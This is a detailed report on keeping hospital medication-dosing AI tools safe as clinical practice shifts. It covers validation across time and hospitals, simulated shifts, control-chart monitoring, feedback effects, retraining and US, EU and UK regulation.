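A trial shows how a tool performed with the patients, drugs and protocols the hospital had at the time, and all of these change. A practice shift is a change in patients, drugs, protocols, measurements or records that makes past data a poorer guide. It can make a safe tool unsafe even if nobody has changed the software.

| What changes | Example | First response |
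|---|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital opens a transplant unit, so more insulin patients take steroids | Withhold recommendations for the new group until the team has tested it |
| Guideline or protocol | Surgeons adopt a recovery protocol that relies less on opioids | Test the tool on patients treated under the protocol, then retrain if necessary |
| Drug product or concentration | The pharmacy doubles the strength of norepinephrine syringes | Correct the conversion before the first new syringe reaches the ward |
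| Laboratory method | A new glucose meter reads 15 mg/dL higher than the old one | Convert the readings |
| Record-keeping | A new record system stores heparin in millilitres instead of units | Correct the conversion |

Surgical recovery protocols can greatly reduce opioid use. *Improved analgesia and reduced post-operative nausea and vomiting* compares 276 mastectomy patients treated before such a protocol with 96 treated under it. Average opioid use fell from 163.8 to 111.4 mg of oral morphine equivalent, so a tool that kept recommending the old average would recommend 47% more than patients used under the protocol. One study in the review *Enhanced Recovery after Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* found a proportionally much larger drop in morphine use during the operation, from 16.02 to 1.92 mg.

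Opioid use can also rise. *Old Versus New*, a comparison of knee replacements in two periods, reports that the interval between as-needed opioid doses shortened from 4–6 hours in 2000 to 1–2 hours in 2020. Patients in the later period used more opioid on the first day after surgery, even after adjustment for other differences.

Switching to a new product can change a dose's effect even when the number of units stays the same. *Bovine and porcine heparins* reports that a heparin made from cattle had only about 70% of the activity its manufacturer stated. A patient prescribed 1,000 units of it would get about 700. A tool that learned from such patients would recommend about 1,430 units to get the effect of 1,000, which would be a 43% overdose once the hospital returned to an accurately labelled product. *Bovine Mucosal Heparins Are Comparable to Porcine Mucosal Heparin* reports that the FDA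 sees bringing cattle heparin back to the US market as a way to prevent shortages. Cattle heparin is naturally weaker by weight, but this does not affect doses measured in units if the label is accurate.

Changes in how a hospital measures or records data alter the numbers the tool receives, even though patients' needs stay the same. The change in kidney-function equations was one example. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another. Its data came from two record systems that listed heparin variously as "units", "ml" and "units/ml", and the researchers had to convert all the entries before training a model.

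### Changes in inputs and changes in a dose's effect

Let $x$ be a patient's recorded condition, $d$ the dose and $y$ the outcome. The records a tool learns from then have three parts:

$$P(x,d,y)=P(x)\,P(d\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,d)$$

When different patients arrive, $P(x)$ changes, but the tool's doses may still be right for them if it learned from enough similar patients. When clinicians start dosing similar patients differently, $P(d\mid x)$ changes, and a tool that copies clinicians becomes out of date. When the same dose starts to have a different effect in patients with the same recorded characteristics, $P(y\mid x,d)$ changes, and the tool's doses can be wrong even for the patients it used to dose well.

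A single change in practice can alter both which drugs patients receive and how the dose of one drug relates to their outcomes. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the guideline threshold for adding vasopressin as a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25–0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold from 0.37 to 0.20. A patient on 0.30 of norepinephrine will now usually receive vasopressin too, so the same norepinephrine dose will be associated with a higher blood pressure. A model that doesn't include vasopressin as an input would attribute the whole improvement to norepinephrine.

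Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, compared changes in patients with changes in dosing. They trained models on one slice of a Boston hospital's intensive-care records and tested them on the others, predicting nine vital signs at the next measurement. These are the average errors for PatchTST, a general-purpose forecasting model, and for simply assuming that each vital sign stays the same:

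| Difference between training and test patients | PatchTST | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.93 | 10.57 |
| Era | 8.92 | 10.86 |
| Age | 9.68 | 10.86 |
| Amount of sedative | 11.60 | 10.91 |
| Amount of vasopressor | 12.15 | 10.83 |

PatchTST performed well on data from a different era but worse than no model when the amount of vasopressor changed. Confounding by indication is a likely reason. Patients get vasopressors when their blood pressure is falling, so a model can learn that the drug lowers it. When Xu and colleagues set the recorded doses to zero, PatchTST's predictions moved in the direction pharmacology would suggest only 36% of the time. Their own model, which uses 70 rules about which way each drug moves each vital sign, did so 86% of the time, and its error on the vasopressor test was 9.42.

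The vasopressor test compared the quarter of treated patients who got the least vasopressor with the quarter who got the most. The second group was probably much sicker, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a change in practice. Still, if clinicians dosed in much the same way throughout the later years used for testing, a good result on those years is only weak evidence that a tool would work under a new dosing protocol.

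A hospital can often tell the kinds of shift apart by comparing the effect of the same dose in similar patients before and after the shift. If average glucose rises but each unit of insulin still lowers it by the same amount, the patients have probably changed. If each unit lowers it less, the cause could be the insulin, the pump, the meter or another drug. The pharmacy and laboratory can then check each of these, for example by testing the same blood samples on the old and new meters.

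### Later years and other hospitals

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their patients for testing. Those patients come from the same years and wards as the rest, so a random split conceals changes in practice over time and differences between institutions, as Zhao points out. A better test is to train the tool on patients from earlier years and run it on patients from later ones.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis prediction model on data from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have on patients from 2008–2010.

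Two studies of models that predict death in intensive care have designs a dosing team could copy. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) trained models on patients from one era of a hospital's record system. The researchers then tested the models, without refitting them, on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 patients at 204 others. Testing at the same hospital first helps to locate a problem, because a drop in performance there can't come from a change of hospital.

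*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) divided 82 hospitals so that none supplied both training and test patients. Within a single hospital, it also left out each of six intensive-care units in turn. A team can do the same with protocols, for instance by training an opioid tool without any patients from the recovery protocol and then measuring the signed dose error on those patients. A large error would suggest that the tool may also recommend wrong doses under the next protocol the surgeons adopt.

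Dosing studies have mostly tested other hospitals rather than later years, and the loss varies widely:

| Tool | Average error at the original hospital | Average error elsewhere | Error measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR (insulin) | 1.10 units | 1.20 units | Doses clinicians gave |
| GLUCOSE (insulin) | 0.90 units an hour | 1.90 units an hour | Two specialists' doses |
| Seoul model (warfarin) | 0.9 mg a day | 1.8 mg a day | Dose at discharge |

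The small loss that Wang and colleagues found for RL-DITR shows only that clinicians at the two sites dosed in similar ways.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) describe the Seoul model in *Machine learning models to predict the warfarin discharge dosage using clinical information*. They trained it on inpatients at a Korean hospital and tested it on 891 intensive-care patients in Boston. In Seoul, the model was clearly more accurate than the physicians' first dose, which was off by 1.3 mg. In Boston, the model and the physicians were both off by 1.8 mg.

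Patients in Seoul and Boston differed greatly in average weight (63.5 kg and 87.6 kg) and in the rate of kidney disease (9.6% and 32.8%). The discharge dose was also a less reliable standard in Boston, where patients stayed 8 days on average, compared with 14 in Seoul. The final INR averaged 2.2 in both places, but its standard deviation was 0.5 in Seoul and 0.8 in Boston. If the values follow a bell curve, about 60% of Seoul patients and 44% of Boston patients went home with an INR in the target range of 2 to 3. Some of the model's extra error in Boston may therefore come from discharge doses that hadn't yet proved right. Physicians' error was also larger there, which is consistent with this explanation.

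Other research suggests that large losses are common. *Nonlinear Machine Learning in Warfarin Dose Prediction*, a review, gives average errors of 1.47 to 10.86 mg a week in development studies and 12.07 to 17.59 mg when researchers validated a model on a different dataset. (The two ranges come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the loss for any one tool.)

Changes in hospital practice can also affect pharmacokinetic models. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* describes a comparison of 31 vancomycin models in which the estimated share of patients reaching the target exposure differed more than threefold among them. Adapting a model to local patients reduced prediction error by only 2–13% in children.

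### Simulated shifts and altered inputs

To test for changes that haven't happened yet, the team has to simulate them. It can add 15 mg/dL to every glucose reading, halve the recorded concentration of a drug, or make insulin 30% weaker in a simulator, then measure how far the recommended doses move and check whether the safety limits catch dangerous doses. Zhao recommends basing these tests on changes that hospitals have seen or could plausibly see, including staff shortages and drugs that become unavailable.

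The glucose test can reveal a fault in the evaluation as well as in the doses. GLUCOSE's reward formula gives a glucose of 130 mg/dL a score of 0.03 and a glucose of 145 mg/dL the maximum score of 0.2. If a new meter reads 15 mg/dL too high, patients at 130 will appear perfectly controlled, and the tool's score will improve while its doses get worse.

The team should also remove inputs one at a time. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) notes that some intensive-care databases contain few readings of mean arterial pressure, so a vasopressor tool may reach a hospital where a key input is usually missing. Desman and colleagues filled gaps in GLUCOSE's data by carrying the last value forward. This is standard for past records, but a live tool built the same way could keep recommending doses for hours after a data feed failed, unless each reading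 had an expiry time.

Altering a model's inputs can also expose faulty logic that ordinary scores miss. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) compared two models that recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. One, MedDT, imitated clinicians much more closely and scored higher on off-policy evaluation (65.29 against 63.43). The researchers then raised every patient's lactate and left everything else unchanged, for which guidelines would suggest more treatment. The other model increased treatment by about 10%, but MedDT cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels.

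Ren and Liao think MedDT learned this from the records of dying patients. Clinicians often withdraw vasopressors when they switch a patient to comfort care. By then the patient's lactate is often very high, and the record doesn't label the change of goal. If they are right, the model would also be vulnerable to a shift in practice, since hospitals differ greatly in how often they withdraw treatment.

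The test is limited because lactate rarely changes alone and following guidelines doesn't guarantee better outcomes. When Ren and Liao repeated some of their tests on a second database, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone. But the second database comes from the same Boston hospital and covers some of the same years, so this result is weak evidence about other hospitals.

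### What to monitor after launch

Hospital staff plan most changes in practice. For example, the pharmacy knows when a new product will arrive, and the laboratory knows when it will change its method. The tool's team will learn of these changes fastest if the departments notify it before each one, and it can use monitoring to detect changes that nobody reported.

| What to monitor | Example | How soon it can show a problem | Weakness |
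|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of glucose results that are missing or old | Hours | Many changes are harmless |
| Recommended doses | Average insulin rate; share of doses at the cap | Days | Sicker patients may need different doses |
| Overrides | How often clinicians change the dose, and in which direction | Days | Clinicians may accept wrong doses |
| Outcomes | Time in range; low glucose | Days to weeks | Staffing and other treatments also affect them |
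| Subgroup results | Signed dose error in patients with kidney disease | Weeks to months | Few patients |

The direction of overrides is often more informative than the rate. Suppose clinicians override 10% of the tool's insulin recommendations every month, but the share of overrides that lower the dose rises from half to nine-tenths. The tool has probably started to recommend too much insulin.

#### A control chart for dose error

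A control chart plots an average over time and raises an alarm when it moves further than chance would explain. If individual dose errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the hospital averages $n$ patients, the usual limits around the normal average are

$$\pm\frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With a standard deviation of 30% and 50 patients a week, the limits are $\pm 3\times30/\sqrt{50}$, or about ±13%. If nothing has changed, a weekly average falls outside them about once in 370 weeks. A hospital running 20 such charts would have a false alarm about every 19 weeks, which is manageable.

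For a subgroup of five patients a week, the limits are about ±40%. Suppose the subgroup is patients with kidney disease, and a new laboratory method makes their doses 20% too high. The average for all 50 patients seen each week rises by only 2 percentage points, and the main chart would take about three years on average to raise an alarm. The subgroup's own weekly chart would take about 15 weeks, and by then about 75 patients would have had doses that were too high.

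Averaging over several weeks narrows the limits but delays each result:

| Averaging period | Patients | Limits | Average time to an alarm if doses are 20% too high | If doses are 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | ±40% | 15 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 20 | ±20% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 40 | ±14% | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |

These times assume that the problem starts on the first day of a period. Pooling four weeks nearly halves the delay for the 20% error but triples it for the 50% error, so a hospital that pools should keep the weekly chart as well.

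A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids most of this trade-off by carrying each week's excess forward. If $e_t$ is the subgroup's average error in week $t$, in percentage points above normal, the chart for overdosing could be

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+e_t-10)$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ passes 45. When doses are 20% too high, the sum grows by about 10 a week and passes 45 in the fifth week. When they are 50% too high, it usually does so in the second. False alarms are about as rare as on the high side of the weekly chart. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects underdosing. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a CUSUM chart for tools whose normal performance the hospital doesn't know exactly in advance, which is the usual situation after a small trial.

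All these charts depend on knowing which dose proved right, and that takes time. Warfarin patients may need weeks to reach a stable dose, so the total delay in detecting a change is those weeks plus the chart's own delay. The team should also chart the share of dangerously high and low doses. If even one dose is based on another patient's data, the team should investigate the same day, whatever the charts show.

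### When the tool's advice shapes the data

Once clinicians follow a tool, it influences the outcomes in the hospital's new records. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains this with a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Clinicians who trust the model arrange more follow-up for high-risk patients. If the follow-up works, fewer of them return, and correct predictions look like false alarms. A dosing tool can have the same problem. If it warns that 5 units of insulin will cause low glucose, and the nurse gives 2 units and glucose stays normal, the records can't show whether the warning was right.

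Feedback can also hide errors. Suppose patients need 5 units of insulin an hour and the tool recommends 6. Clinicians accept nine recommendations in ten and give 5 units otherwise, so the average recorded dose is 5.9. A new version trained to predict recorded doses will recommend about 5.9. Its average error against those records will be almost zero, but its recommendations will still be 0.9 units too high, compared with 1 unit before. At the 98.9% acceptance rate in the iNCDSS trial, about 90% of the original error would remain after ten rounds of retraining.

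The range of doses given to similar patients also narrows once the tool is in use. Before, different clinicians might have given these patients anything from 3 to 8 units. Afterwards nearly all of them get 6, so the records contain too few patients on 5 units to show that 5 is better.

Hospitals can limit the damage in several ways, but each has drawbacks. One is to switch the recommendations off for a set period, such as one week in eight. With 50 patients a week, this quickly gives a useful comparison, but staff remember what the tool used to recommend, and the week may differ from others for reasons such as a holiday or a flu outbreak.

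Withholding recommendations from a random tenth of patients gives a fairer comparison, since both groups are on the ward at the same time. But it is slow, because a tenth of 50 patients a week is only five. The limits on the weekly average are then back to ±40%, and collecting 50 patients takes ten weeks. Withholding recommendations is also hard to justify if earlier trials have shown that the tool helps.

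Randomised variation keeps the tool on but varies its advice. When clinicians would consider 4 and 5 units equally reasonable, the software recommends one of them at random and records the probability of that choice. Off-policy evaluation can then use exact probabilities instead of estimates, and the records keep some variety in doses. The method can only compare doses that are already close, and it may need thousands of patients to find a difference. An ethics committee would also have to approve it. Zhao warns that the rapid randomisation researchers use for phone messages would be unethical for high-risk treatments.

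The cheapest option is to have clinicians state their own choice of dose before they see the tool's, for a random sample of recommendations. This does not expose any patient to a different treatment, but clinicians who have used the tool for a year will probably have started to choose doses closer to its recommendations. For most hospitals, it would be sensible to combine this sample with a small random group without recommendations.

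### What retraining can and cannot fix

Retraining is the wrong response to many shifts. If the pharmacy has changed a drug's concentration, the team needs to correct the conversion, and a model retrained on the uncorrected records would learn the mistake. Retraining makes sense when patients' needs or the effects of doses have really changed and enough new data exist. After a new recovery protocol, for example, the tool needs an input showing which patients are on it, because retraining on their records without that input would produce doses between the old need and the new one.

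A study of prolonged opioid use shows how much retraining can help, and whom it can leave behind. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model that predicts which surgical patients will get a new opioid prescription 90 to 180 days after their operation. It doesn't recommend doses, but a hospital might use it to decide how much to prescribe. The researchers took a model built on 41,929 patients at Stanford, ran it on 397,150 patients in the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), then retrained it on VHA data. They measured how well it ranked patients by risk (0.5 is chance):

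| Model and test patients | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Original model, Stanford | 0.74 |
| Original model, VHA | 0.70 |
| Retrained model, VHA | 0.82 |

The outcome occurred in 34.3% of VHA patients, compared with 14.7% at Stanford. Before retraining, the model scored 0.63 for VHA patients who had taken opioids before surgery and 0.68 for those who hadn't. It also scored slightly lower for Hispanic patients and for those with severe other illnesses. Retraining raised the overall score from 0.70 to 0.82 and improved the scores of most groups. But Naderalvojoud and colleagues report that disparities remained for these three patient groups, which a hospital would have missed if it had looked only at the overall score.

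They also measured net benefit, which weighs correct warnings against false ones. If a clinician acts whenever the predicted risk is above $p$,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model became useful at a risk threshold of about 20% for patients in general, but only at about 50% for those who had taken opioids before surgery. A clinician who wanted to act at a 20% risk would therefore do as well by treating all patients with prior opioid use as high-risk as by using the model.

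Some of that difference comes from how net benefit is calculated. The net benefit of treating everyone as high-risk falls to zero when the threshold $p$ equals the share of patients who have the outcome, so a threshold near 0.5 mostly reflects how common prolonged use was in this group. The lower ranking scores are better evidence that the model works less well for these patients.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues suggest separate models for patients with and without earlier opioid use. Changing the algorithm alone didn't solve the problem, because on the VHA data a more complex method narrowed the gaps for depression and ethnicity but widened them for sex and obesity. All the data came from operations between 2008 and 2019, so the score of 0.82 doesn't measure how well the retrained model would perform today.

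### Updating, rolling back and withdrawing a tool

Evidence for a dosing tool doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version. At a minimum, the team should repeat the checks by patient group and operation, run the new version silently beside the old one, and review every patient for whom the two doses differ by more than a preset amount. If there are many such patients, the new version needs another period of supervised use. Some updates also need a regulator's approval.

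The version number stored with each recommendation should cover the unit conversions, the dose limits and the list of inputs as well as the model, so that the hospital can trace every patient who received doses from a faulty version.

Rolling back to the previous version fixes a problem only if the update caused it. If the laboratory has changed how it measures glucose, the old version will handle the new results just as badly. The team should test the old version on current data before relying on it, and should be ready to switch the tool off.

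It helps to agree in advance which events will stop the tool, for which patients, and for how long. For example, a dose based on the wrong patient's data could stop the tool throughout the hospital until someone finds the cause. A chart alarm for patients with kidney disease could stop it for those patients only. A planned change, such as a new heparin product, could stop it from the day of the change until the pharmacist has checked the conversion on real orders. The nurse in charge should be able to stop the tool on a ward at any hour without waiting for the developer.

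The team should withdraw a tool permanently if it can no longer show a benefit over the ward protocol, if the developer stops maintaining it, or if too few patients still fit its intended use. Staff then have to dose without it, which some may never have done if the tool has been in use for several years. Regular weeks with the tool switched off, which the hospital may already need for monitoring, also give staff practice with the ward protocol.

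## What regulators require in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The legally required checks depend on where the hospital is, who built the tool, and sometimes on details such as whether the screen shows one dose or three. A hypothetical example is a tool for adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards. Each morning it reads finger-prick glucose results, meals and other medicines from the hospital record, then recommends the day's long-acting insulin dose and a dose for each meal. A company trained it on data from past patients, and a doctor or nurse confirms every dose.

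### Is the tool a medical device in the United States?

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, so the FDA doesn't review it. The criteria are set by statute, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets them.

| To escape device rules, the software must | Ward insulin tool |
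|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse a medical image, signal or pattern | Uncertain; depends on how often it reads glucose |
| 2. Display or analyse medical information | Met, if the glucose readings don't count as a pattern |
| 3. Support a health professional's decision without directing treatment | Probably fails, because it gives one specific dose |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis and not rely mainly on the software | Possible for long-acting insulin; probably fails for mealtime doses |

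The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information and the output of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Four finger-prick results a day fall between the two, and the FDA's examples could support either classification. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can stay outside device law, but software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, or repeated tests for heart damage over 24 hours, is a device. A tool that used hourly glucose readings, as GLUCOSE does, would almost certainly count as a device too.

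FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the FDA has dropped the language in its 2022 guidance that classed software with a single, specific output as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic.

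Insulin doesn't fit that exception well. If the tool recommends 22 units, a specialist could often defend 20 or 24. The developer could show all three doses, since the FDA accepts a list of treatment options. That might help the tool avoid review but wouldn't necessarily make it safer, because offering options made little difference in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

Time pressure can also make the tool a device, because the FDA doesn't think a clinician facing an urgent decision has time to review the basis for a recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026) of the FDA explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under criterion 3 but still does under criterion 4. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to urgency. The exception for single recommendations doesn't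 cover a tool that fails criterion 4. For example, the FDA would not enforce device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but it would for one that predicts risk over the next 24 hours.

The guidance's one example of insulin dosing is an app that calculates a patient's mealtime dose from food, glucose and expected activity. The FDA calls it a device because its user is a patient, not a health professional, and because the decision is time-critical. The ward tool has professional users, but its mealtime doses are just as urgent. Under the same guidance, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can avoid device rules, but software that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning can't.

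The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, inputs, method, training data and validation results in plain language so that clinicians can review the basis for a dose. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data. Machine-learning tools can allow this kind of review, but the FDA describes a mammography tool trained on 100,000 cases that doesn't, partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its recommendations. Showing those variables may satisfy the FDA, though in the experiments described earlier it didn't reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice.

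The ward tool is therefore probably a device. The FDA reviewed Glucommander and EndoTool as devices too.

### FDA review and plans for updates

The usual route for a moderate-risk device is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no suitable product exists, the company can ask the FDA to classify the tool as a new type of device. The company has to define the intended use, analyse hazards, test the software and control later changes. It may not have to run a clinical trial, so clearance alone doesn't show that patients do better with the tool.

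After launch, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The hospital must also report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

A significant change to a tool normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If it follows the approved plan, it can release those changes without another submission.

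For the ward tool, the plan might allow retraining every six months with the same inputs and dose cap. It could require each new version to keep the average signed dose error within 5% overall and within 15% in each named patient group, without increasing the share of doses that are more than 20% too high. If a new version failed these requirements in patients with kidney disease, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to extend the tool to children, because changes must stay within the tool's intended use.

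### Discrimination and transparency rules for US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to decision-support tools, whether or not they are medical devices. It gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

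The ward tool probably uses age and sex, so it would be on the hospital's list. The rule doesn't forbid those inputs or set a limit on dose errors. A hospital could show reasonable effort by comparing signed dose errors between groups and recording what it did about any difference. Federal health rules are changing quickly, so a hospital should confirm the current text before relying on it.

Hospitals are about to lose one source of information for checking these tools. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about predictive tools in certified health-record software, including who paid for each tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They also had to manage each tool's risks. The requirement applied only to tools supplied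 as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

A federal rule, HTI-5, removes these requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The government proposed cutting 34 of the 60 certification criteria and eventually cut 14, but it still dropped the AI "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). A hospital can still require the same 31 items in its purchase contract.

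### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

EU device law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A tool that recommends doses clearly qualifies as one.

The ward tool's risk class depends on the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A large insulin overdose can kill, so the ward tool could be class III, though a developer might argue for IIb because a clinician confirms each dose and nurses can treat low glucose. In all three classes, the company needs a certificate from a notified body,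 an independent organisation that assesses devices. The company must also evaluate the clinical evidence and keep monitoring the tool after launch.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. The developer must:

- manage risks throughout the tool's life
- check the training data for gaps and biases that could harm people
- design the tool so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it
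- meet suitable standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The hospital, as the user, must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. The Act requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives the same date after the amendment's adoption. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

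The duties could change again before they start. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could write similar requirements into device law. During the Omnibus talks, the European Parliament wanted a single route for devices, but the member states preferred parallel rules and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers.

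The proposal is still under consideration as part of a separate reform of device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final law, developers should plan for August 2028.

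### Device law and clinical safety standards in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. In Great Britain, software that only gives advice can fall into class I, the lowest risk class. The company then declares the tool compliant itself and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The same tool could therefore need an outside assessment in the EU but not in Great Britain. Software that controls or influences another device, such as an insulin pump, takes that device's class. Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU law. The government has long planned to raise the class of much medical software.

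Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices on the British market. They must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths sooner.

The NHS in England also applies two clinical safety standards to health software, whatever its device class. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs and uses the software. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. For the ward tool, the company might show that the software rejects a glucose result without a unit. The hospital would have to show that its laboratory feed supplies the unit and that staff know what to do when no dose appears.

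The 2018 editions are version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160. NHS England has been reviewing both, so a team should check for newer versions before it starts. Neither standard specifically requires a breakdown of dose errors by patient group, but equality law requires public hospitals to consider how their decisions affect disabled people and people of different races, ages and sexes.

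This is how the main duties divide for the ward tool, assuming that it is a device:

| Check | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Company | Company | Company and hospital |
| Evidence about the doses | Company; equivalence to an existing device may be enough | Company, through a clinical evaluation | Company, under device law |
| Results by patient group | Hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination | Company must examine data for bias from August 2028 | Public hospital must consider equality |
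| Trained oversight | No federal duty specific to such tools | Hospital, from August 2028 | Hospital, as part of its safety case |
| Incident reports | Company and hospital | Company; hospital too from August 2028 | Company |

None of the three jurisdictions specifically requires a silent trial, an off-policy evaluation or a randomised trial for a tool that recommends medication doses. A hospital that wants that evidence has to ask for it or collect it.

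### What falls between the rules

US law defines a device by its intended use, even if a hospital builds it, but the FDA has mostly dealt with companies that sell software, and its approach to hospitals' own tools is less clear. The EU lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices, if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Hospitals must still meet the basic safety requirements, document the tool and review their experience with it. Such a tool is probably exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties because no outside body has to assess it.

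In Great Britain, device law generally doesn't cover a tool that a hospital makes and uses only within its own organisation. In England, the hospital must still meet two standards, DCB0129 as the tool's maker and DCB0160 as its user. But the hospital doesn't need a regulator's permission, and the people who built the tool may also judge whether it is safe, so an independent reviewer from another hospital would help.

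Tools that fall outside device law in the United States have a similar problem, because a developer can decide for itself that its software meets the four criteria, without asking the FDA to confirm this. Once HTI-5 takes effect, the criterion on independent review will be the main federal pressure on such a developer to describe its data and validation, and the hospital may be the only one to notice if it describes them badly.

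A doctor can also ask a general-purpose chatbot for an insulin dose. Whether the law treats software as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states, and a company that sells a general assistant may not have stated a medical purpose. In that case, the hospital has no intended-use statement, hazard analysis or validation for the dose. The hospital should forbid this use or put the chatbot through the same checks as any other dosing recommender.

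The EU's AI Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A developer that launches the ward tool in early 2028 could avoid the new duties for years by not changing its design significantly.

### Should review be lighter?

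Supporters of lighter review argue that rules cost money and delay useful tools. If the ward tool would prevent low glucose in thousands of patients, delaying it a year for extra paperwork harms the patients who go without it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presenting the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", though in Covington's view the guidance keeps most of the FDA's existing policies. ONC, the federal office behind HTI-5, expects fewer requirements to increase competition and give hospitals more choice (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

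European manufacturers want one compliance route instead of parallel duties under the AI Act and device law, which both cover risk management, documentation and monitoring. This overlap is a good reason to merge the procedures, but not to drop the AI Act's additional requirements, such as examining training data for bias.

TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that the reform of device law would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks and weakening AI requirements. It suggests lighter, cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, rather than lower requirements for everyone. Both sides have a financial interest in the reform, because manufacturers pay testing organisations for these assessments.

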